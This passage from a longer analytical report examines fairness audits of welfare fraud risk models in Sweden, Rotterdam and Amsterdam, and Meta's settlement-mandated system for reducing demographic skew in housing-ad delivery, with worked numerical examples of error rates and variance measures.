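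For people of foreign background, precision gives the opposite result. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and the model flags 100 people of foreign background, with 60% of those flags correct, and 40 people of Swedish background, with 50% correct. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the ratios in the table. The model would send investigators to 40 people of foreign background who had done nothing wrong, compared with 20 in the other group. An auditor who checked only precision would still conclude that the model treated people of Swedish background worse.

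People of foreign background also made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the mistakes in the random sample, so higher precision is not enough to vindicate the agency. The model selected only about one applicant in 190. When a model selects so few people from the top of its ranking, a modest difference in average risk between two groups can become a large difference in how often they are investigated. The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people of Swedish background, graduates and people with above-median incomes.

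The reporters resampled the data 10,000 times to check that the differences were not due to chance, and the agency did not dispute their design or results. But the data are from 2017, and the agency refused to supply later years, so the disparities may have changed since. The dataset also came in five separate versions, one for each characteristic, which nobody could merge, so the analysis could not have detected a disparity specific to, for example, women of foreign background.

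### A test the agency set for itself

After rejecting ISF's test, the agency wrote its own, which the reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request. It works in steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency stops there.
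2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of all the model's selections with its share of the correct ones. A gap of more than 10 percentage points is another failure.
3. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Suppose women are half the random sample and 79% of the model's selections. Women pass the first step because their share has not doubled, even though the model selects nearly four women for each man. Men's share has fallen by more than half, from 50% to 21%, so they would fail this step if the agency tested them separately. But they would then go to the second step, which is very easy to pass. With the gap in precision found in 2017, men would make up about 22% of the correct selections, only one point more than their share of all selections. The agency could keep using the model without adjusting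 it.

The second step is lenient because it never compares precision directly between groups. In the same example, if 60% of the flags on men were correct, the model would fail only if the figure for women fell to about 35%.

The first step has a similar weakness. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a foreign background and the model selects them at 2.5 times the rate of everyone else. They would make up about 45% of its selections, which is less than double their share of applicants and less than 30 points above it. The model would pass this step, and the agency would never check whether the extra investigations were justified.

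Some tolerance is reasonable, because a random sample usually differs slightly from the population. But in a sample of 1,047 people, chance would rarely move a 50% share by more than about 3 points, so a limit of 30 points allows for far more than sampling error.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the agency's procedure. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second. The model that had failed ISF's test would therefore have passed the agency's. The agency confirmed that it used the procedure but would not disclose the results or how often it had used it.

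Upstart had also insisted on its own standard of accuracy, but its monitor could examine that standard and publish its objections. In Sweden, outsiders learned the thresholds only through a records request and could apply them only to data that were years old.

### A human decision and a need for secrecy

Anders Viseth, who oversaw the fraud model, argued that being flagged is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also told Computer Weekly that everyone entitled to the benefit would get it, whether or not the model had flagged them (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

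This is a better defence than Michigan's agency had, since MiDAS could issue fraud findings with no human involved. Swedish investigators did clear people, which is why the dataset contains false positives. But the investigator decides only the outcome of the case. The model had already determined who would wait for their money while an investigator went through their bank records, and being cleared later does not undo this. The agency's position is also hard to reconcile with its own procedure for testing equal treatment. When asked why it needed one if selection did no harm, the agency answered only that it had thought this "appropriate".

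The agency argued that people who knew how the model worked could avoid detection. This is plausible for some details. For example, if claims for single days scored lower than claims for whole weeks, a cheat who knew this could split up a claim. But the argument does not apply to error rates by sex or foreign background, which the agency also withheld. Parents cannot change where they were born to lower their score, and ISF had already published results of this kind. When the reporters asked how such figures would help anyone cheat, the agency declined to explain.

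The agency's case for secrecy also depended on how much fraud there was. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor of this benefit each year, including 800 million to people who cheated. For these figures, case workers had checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without checking whether the parent had meant to deceive. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. The agency would not justify its choice of two, again saying this might help fraudsters.

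Few of the suspected frauds ended in a conviction. The agency investigated 5,520 cases involving this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Fraud could still be common, since investigators miss some of it and intent is hard to prove. But the agency's estimate depended too heavily on an unexplained cutoff to justify withholding basic results.

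### The inquiry and the withdrawal

The reporters published their findings on 27 November 2024, and Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system immediately, but the agency did not. On 19 June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), which cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. IMY asked what personal data the agency processed, how any AI system worked and whether the agency had assessed the risks to privacy. It planned to ask more specific questions about the law later, and warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or, in some cases, impose a fine.

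In a reply that IMY received on 5 September, the agency wrote that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, which would have been about six weeks after IMY's letter. It had no current plans to bring the model back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. Its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), does not address whether that processing had been lawful.

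The agency gave Computer Weekly a different reason for the withdrawal, saying it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI Act. The timing suggests that IMY's letter played a part, but both explanations could be true.

The withdrawal was a real improvement for parents who applied after that summer, and it came much sooner than a contested ruling would have. But IMY did not ask the agency to review the cases of people it had wrongly flagged. The agency probably had less to repay than those in Michigan or Australia, because investigators had cleared these people instead of charging them with false debts. Most of them, though, did not know that an algorithm had selected them, so they had little chance of seeking redress for the delays on their own.

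The data protection officer's question from 2020 also remained unanswered. In May 2025 the agency reported that it used risk profiles for other benefits too, and that it had built some of its profiles with machine learning. It could have learned from a ruling whether those profiles were lawful. The Australian government had tried to avoid a ruling in Madeleine Masterton's case. There is no evidence that the Swedish agency withdrew its model for that reason, but the withdrawal did avoid a ruling.

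### What replaced the model

A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency now receives absence data from employers, "among other data", and expects the data to be fairly accurate. The agency has not explained exactly how it uses them. If it checks whether a parent who claimed for Tuesday was off work that day, that is a clear improvement on a risk score, because it tests the claim itself instead of the parent's resemblance to people who made mistakes.

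But absence records cannot show whether the child was ill, and the agency's 2018 risk analysis listed parents staying home with a healthy child as one of the main risks. The agency still has random checks, tips from the public and information from other authorities to find such cases. It has published no figures on how accurate the new checks are or whether they fall more heavily on some groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disparities have gone.

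Swedish agencies seldom look for such disparities on their own initiative. According to *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, seven large agencies, including Försäkringskassan, rely mainly on complaints to discover ethnic discrimination in their decisions. Försäkringskassan had occasionally compared refusal rates for people born in Sweden and abroad, but not to find out whether discrimination explained the differences. Several agencies were unsure whether privacy law allowed them to analyse people's origins, and most had not investigated what they could do. The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go undetected and told the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for it.

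In July 2026 the government also appointed an inquiry into how agencies may use personal data to prevent incorrect payments (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar*, 2026).

IMY is now examining another public agency's model more closely. The state employment service uses an AI tool to help decide which jobseekers to refer to a support programme, based on characteristics such as country of birth, disability, sex and age. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reported in November that IMY would investigate whether the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions and whether jobseekers know about it. IMY planned to send six people to spend a full day going through the tool with the service's staff, instead of starting with a written questionnaire.

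## Welfare risk scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: one opened to outsiders, one built with safeguards

Sweden's benefits agency never let reporters see its fraud model, but two Dutch cities shared theirs. Rotterdam had used its model for about four years when auditors objected to it in 2021, and journalists later examined it in detail. Amsterdam knew about such failures and designed safeguards before its model affected anyone. In a pilot on real applicants, Amsterdam's model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

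### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates up to 6,000 of them a year. In 2016 the city and the consulting firm Accenture started building a model to help choose whom to investigate. In a 2017 pilot, the city investigated 151 people with high risk scores and a randomly selected control group. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's own project report, states that about 40% of the investigations of high scorers ended with the city stopping the benefit or demanding money back, against 30% in the control group. The city stopped the benefits of 22% of the high scorers, against 9% of the control group. The project team concluded that the model worked and could save about €2 million a year.

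The later version that journalists examined had 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number. The model combined these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam trained it on data about 12,707 people it had already investigated, with 315 inputs for each. The city treated the top 10% of scores as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of these people a year. It chose others to investigate at random or by theme, such as single men living in a certain neighbourhood.

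### The audit that led to the pause

In April 2021 the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie*, a report on how Rotterdam managed its algorithms, with the fraud model as an example. According to its summary, the auditors could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the model, and residents had no good way to learn what part it had played in their selection. The auditors could see which inputs the model used, and warned that some, such as poor literacy, could act as proxies and bias the results. They also criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms worked better than older methods, although the 2017 pilot had made such a comparison.

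The city accepted all six recommendations. A trade union and a civil rights group, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully. Rotterdam paused the model later that year. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times had not removed it.

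The Rotterdam auditors had weaker evidence of bias than Sweden's inspectorate, which had measured a disparity in real outcomes. But Rotterdam's staff had reached a similar conclusion, and the city could go back to choosing people at random. The model only picked whom to check, so nobody's payments depended on keeping it.

### What the journalists obtained

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city also provided the list of inputs, its performance tests and its data scientists' handbook. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* explains that this material allowed only a partial audit. The city handed over the trained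 model after the reporters raised the prospect of going to court.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead. The reporters found that the files behind the charts contained the real data, without names or postcodes. The city said this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. The reporters kept it for their analysis, arguing that this was in the public interest, and decided to delete it after publication. They still lacked the outcome of each investigation, so they could not tell whether the groups that scored higher also broke the rules more often.

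### What went into a score

Caseworkers' opinions supplied 54 of the 315 inputs, including judgements about a person's appearance. Other inputs recorded whether someone played sports and how long their last relationship had lasted. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains how Rotterdam turned written comments into numbers. Any comment became a 1 and an empty field became a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their comments. Another input coded each person's language as a number. About half the people in the data had a 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

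To find out which traits raised a score, the reporters made two copies of the data that differed in only one trait. When everyone in one copy was a man and everyone in the other was a woman, the women were 1.25 times as likely to score above the high-risk line. To test language skills, the reporters changed around 20 inputs, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to score above the line. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as one of a single Dutch man to be flagged, although some of the invented people may have had combinations of traits that are rare in real life.

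These tests also separated a trait's own effect from the effects of traits that often accompany it. Parents in the data were about twice as likely as other people to be rated high risk. But when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share rated high risk rose only from the usual 10% to roughly 11%. Most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to have, such as a past long-term relationship. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex, from male to female, raised scores by almost 0.02, because other differences between women and men had hidden part of the effect.

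An auditor with black-box access and realistic cases to feed in could have run these tests too. The training data and code helped explain the results. Age influenced the score far more than anything else, with young people scoring highest. Yet there was very little evidence for this pattern in the training data, which included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

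The data also overstated how common rule-breaking was. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Rotterdam had mixed random checks with tips and themed investigations, which can create a false pattern. Suppose 20% of both men and women break a rule, but the city checks men at random and women only after a tip, and half of the tips are right. The data will then show women breaking rules 2.5 times as often as men. The reporters could not tell how much this kind of selection had distorted the data, because they did not know how the city had selected each person.

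### Better than chance, but mostly wrong

Rotterdam's internal tests found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this means that its flags were correct 50% more often, and 21% of random checks find a breach, then about 32% of its flags would be correct. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, reviewed a chart of the model's correct and false flags at different cutoffs and called its performance "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh given the 2017 pilot, in which high scorers lost their benefits more than twice as often as the control group. But even in the pilot, about 60% of the investigations of high scorers led to neither a stopped benefit nor a repayment.

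Those investigations could be intrusive. Some included home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. In 2021, the model selected Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill, for investigation. She had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother and waited more than five months for the city to close her case, according to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). Investigators found no wrongdoing.

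An independent committee considered which inputs a city could fairly use. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee accepted profiling under strict conditions, alongside random checks. It considered age and missed appointments usable, but rejected sex, postcode, literacy, number of children and visits to a psychologist. It also judged Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people the model selected.

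Rotterdam has since created rules for its algorithms and a public register. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the city's auditors still found weak internal supervision in a 2024 follow-up audit. They also found more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, while the register listed 20 in total. The city had not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms. It proposed revised rules in October 2025, partly in response to the auditors (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

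### Amsterdam builds a simpler model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers there screen every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, so that investigators would check fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, like a credit scorecard. It had 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. The designers left out age, sex and nationality, as well as likely proxies such as postcode. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

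Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register, describes several further safeguards. An employee would check each flag before an investigation began, and a different employee would make the final decision on the benefit. The city assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and used the national auditors' framework. (That framework was demanding: only three of nine government algorithms met all the basic requirements in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).)

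Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but objected to the experiment itself. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also considered the experiment disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors only in the month it planned to start the pilot.

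### Choosing which errors to equalise

Amsterdam defined a fair model as one that wrongly flags the same share of each group. This measure, called the false positive share, is calculated over everyone in the group, while the false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among only the people who did nothing wrong. The figures below, for the first version of Smart Check, come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

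| First version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants on precision, because a larger share of its flags on them were wrong, but worse for non-Dutch applicants on the other measures. The city rejected precision, which it saw as a measure of efficiency more than of harm, and wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

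This is a reasonable aim, but meeting it can still leave honest people in one group worse off. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, those wrong flags would have fallen on the 40% whose applications were fine, giving a false positive rate of 34%, still about 1.3 times the Dutch rate.

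### Reweighting the past

In 2022 Amsterdam ran the first version of its model on about 11 months of past applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

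To correct the model, the city retrained it with some past cases counting for more than others. This invented example uses a standard version of the technique:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

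Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases deserved investigation. After weighting, both figures were 50%. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, but it could have picked up the difference through inputs that vary with nationality. Once the weighted rates are equal, using those inputs as proxies for nationality does much less to improve the model's predictions.

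On the past applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

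Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could, for example, be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The reporters could not test this either, because officials gave them totals for only one characteristic at a time. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote code that officials ran on the real data. This gave the reporters the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city to run the tests properly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

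### The pilot

In mid-2023 Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Stage | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
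| Reweighted model, live applications | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who warranted it. The comparison is imperfect because the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had only older figures for them, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cutoff. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

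The 22% gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 160 people in all. A 22% gap would then mean 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The gap could also come from how city employees decided which flags were wrong, since the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If employees were more willing to clear women than men, the model would appear to flag more women wrongly.

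Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. But he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In its register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still says the model is better than staff at picking applications to investigate.

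### What to conclude from Amsterdam

De Zwart believes the failure confirmed that the idea was wrong from the start. He questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which no bias test can answer. A more successful pilot would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection either, although Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing system, run by caseworkers, discriminatory too.

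People who do not receive benefits may underestimate this opposition. In surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions on benefits than others were. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025).

A more favourable reading is that the pilot worked as intended. Rotterdam's model selected about 1,000 people a year for roughly four years, while Amsterdam stopped after a few months and 1,600 applications. This is a real advantage of planning safeguards early. But the checks before the pilot would not have stopped Smart Check, because the experts had approved it and the reweighted model had passed the city's main bias test. The city discovered the problem only by measuring results on live applicants,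 much as an auditor would with a system already in use. Amsterdam had added a limited trial in advance, along with criteria for judging it and an official willing to end it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about Amsterdam's return to caseworkers after it dropped the model. The city had measured the caseworkers' own bias only because it was building a model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Human selection can also be crude. A Rotterdam man whom reporters call Oran came under investigation in 2018 because officials had decided to check single men. The city said it would withhold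 €6,000 from his benefits, and he spent three years in court before clearing his name.

Rotterdam replaced the model with random selection, which gives everyone the same chance of being investigated. If the earlier 21% figure still holds, nearly four in five of these checks will find nothing. At the 32% precision estimated above, the old model would have found about 50% more breaches with the same number of checks. But random checks give the city more representative data than the mix of cases it used to train the model.

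## Meta's housing ads: a fairness target set by settlement

Amsterdam chose its own measure of fairness and ended its pilot when the model fell short. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negotiated its measure with the US Justice Department. Under a 2022 settlement, the company had to change how its software delivers housing ads and show every four months that it was meeting numerical targets. Meta met the targets, but an outside test found that ads under the new system reached fewer people for the same money.

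### How an ad aimed at everyone can miss some people

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta's software usually decides how much to bid for each person in that audience. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, all the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

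total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. In this invented example, a landlord has aimed an ad at both men and women:

| | A man's auction | A woman's auction |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's bid | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated chance of a click | 1.0% | 0.6% |
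| Quality score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total value | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Best rival ad | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Landlord's ad | wins | loses |

The man sees the ad and the woman does not because the software predicts that he is more likely to click. Over thousands of auctions, a modest difference in predictions can produce a very lopsided audience. This can happen even when the predictions are equal, because if shops bid more to reach women, the landlord's ad will lose more of the auctions for women.

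In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) separated the platform's part in this from the advertiser's. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, so the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference in who saw them, and found that delivery was skewed by sex and race.

The first big settlement, in March 2019, dealt mainly with advertisers' choices. To settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and others, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or certain kinds of location. It also modified a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, but it did not change the auction. Imana and colleagues review later outside tests, which found that the modified tool still produced skewed audiences and that delivery of job and education ads was skewed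 too. Meta (2023) accepts that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot target those groups.

The US housing department had meanwhile filed a complaint that covered delivery as well as targeting. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta and settled with it on the same day in June 2022. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) alleged that Facebook had for years discriminated in delivering housing ads. The department called the suit its first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

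The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System but did not set targets for how well it had to work. The two sides still had to agree on those targets, or the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022. They announced them in January 2023.

### What the system measures

Meta's technical paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a system meant to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience the advertiser chose. To do this, the system compares each group's share of the two audiences.

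The eligible ratio describes the audience the advertiser chose. Meta takes everyone who fits the targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw, so someone who saw 1,000 counts ten times as much as someone who saw 100. A group's eligible ratio is its share of this weighted total. Its delivery ratio is its share of the housing ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta showed that ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

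variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race. Here is an invented ad:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sum of gaps | | | 0.24 |
| Variance | | | 0.12 |

To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's impressions from white and "other" users to Black and Hispanic users. The formula halves the sum because moving one impression narrows the gaps for two groups.

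The settlement's variance limits of 10% and 5% can allow a large disparity for a small group. With the same eligible audience, Meta could give Black users 5% of the impressions instead of 15%, give the other 10% to white users, and still have a variance of exactly 10%. Relative to each group's eligible ratio, Black users would then see the ad only 0.28 times as often as white users. Even at a variance of 5%, that figure could be as low as 0.61, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

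Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It assigns a person to a racial group only when the estimated probability exceeds 50%, whereas Upstart's monitor split people of uncertain race between groups. Meta also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

### How it changes the auction

While an ad is running, the system keeps measuring the ad's variance and adjusts the advertiser's bids through a multiplier. For each potential viewer, a machine learning module raises or lowers the bid according to which change it predicts is most likely to reduce the variance. Its inputs are the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's race or sex.

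In the landlord's auctions, a multiplier of 1.5 on the bid for the woman would raise the ad's total value from 0.08 to 0.11, so she would see the ad. A multiplier of 0.7 on the bid for the man would lower the value from 0.12 to 0.09, so he would not see it. Either change would make the outcome equal, but after the second, neither of them would see the ad. Advertisers cannot tell which change was made, because Meta does not show them the multiplier or its effect on their costs.

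### The targets and the reviewer

The targets apply to coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. Meta had lower targets for the first few months of 2023 and had to meet the full ones by the end of that year. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Full target | Sep–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
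| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the department's consent. For each ad, Meta supplied totals by group and its own variance figure. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly on every target. Because Guidehouse worked from Meta's totals, its check could not detect whether Meta had miscounted who saw the ads.

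Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs. They also describe its work as simply repeating the calculation, which is a little unfair, because Guidehouse created artificial users and ads to test parts of Meta's process. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that in one of these tests, the privacy noise made Meta's results look worse than they were. Without noise, 54.2% of the artificial ads were within the 5% limit, but with noise the average was 32.9%. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. The share of ads within the limit varied much less, from 30.1% to 35.0%, so the method is better suited to checking Meta's overall performance than to judging a particular landlord's ad.

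The tests also exposed a fault in how Meta samples eligible audiences. Meta estimates each audience from a sample of up to 6,000 people, but while investigating one test's results, it discovered that more than a quarter of its samples in late 2023 were smaller than requested. In its third report, from March 2024, Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have passed anyway, although on race it had beaten the 10% target by only 1.3 percentage points. By the fifth report, in October 2024, that margin had grown to 4.5 points.

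Guidehouse could ask for any information it needed to verify the targets, and a court could settle disputes over access. But its job was to check whether Meta had met the targets, not whether the targets helped people looking for homes. Upstart also paid for its monitor, but that monitor could search for a better model and publish its disagreements. According to the California Attorney General's Office, Meta's proposed 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of its platforms also provides for an independent auditor, so the scope of that role will matter again.

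### A test from outside

To compare the same ad with and without the system, Imana and colleagues took ads for things other than housing and labelled one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the system on. They could not use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so every copy would have had to be labelled.

The researchers used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers arranged the lists in a way that let them infer it from viewers' locations. They sent the two copies of each ad to separate audiences so that the copies would not bid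 against each other. Testing each ad three times for race and three times for sex gave 36 pairs.

The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The system had less to correct on sex, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

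But the ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

The test has several weaknesses. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with the system on. This method assumes that the system works and biases the results in its favor, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. The direct figures for the hair product ad are more convincing: 60–65% of its audience was Black without the system and 43–44% with it. The separate audiences may also have attracted different competition from other advertisers. None of the ads was for housing, so a landlord with a large budget might not face the same 12% increase.

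Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in 2023, without agreeing to targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, closer to the result without the system. They tried this with only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that the voluntary version was weaker.

### Meeting the target without the intended benefit

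Part of the problem is that Meta can meet the target in ways that do little for people looking for homes. Imana and colleagues make three criticisms.

First, the target counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions. If they also each make up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

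The target also gives small and large ads equal weight. Meta may exceed the 10% limit on race for 19% of ads, and these can be the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%.

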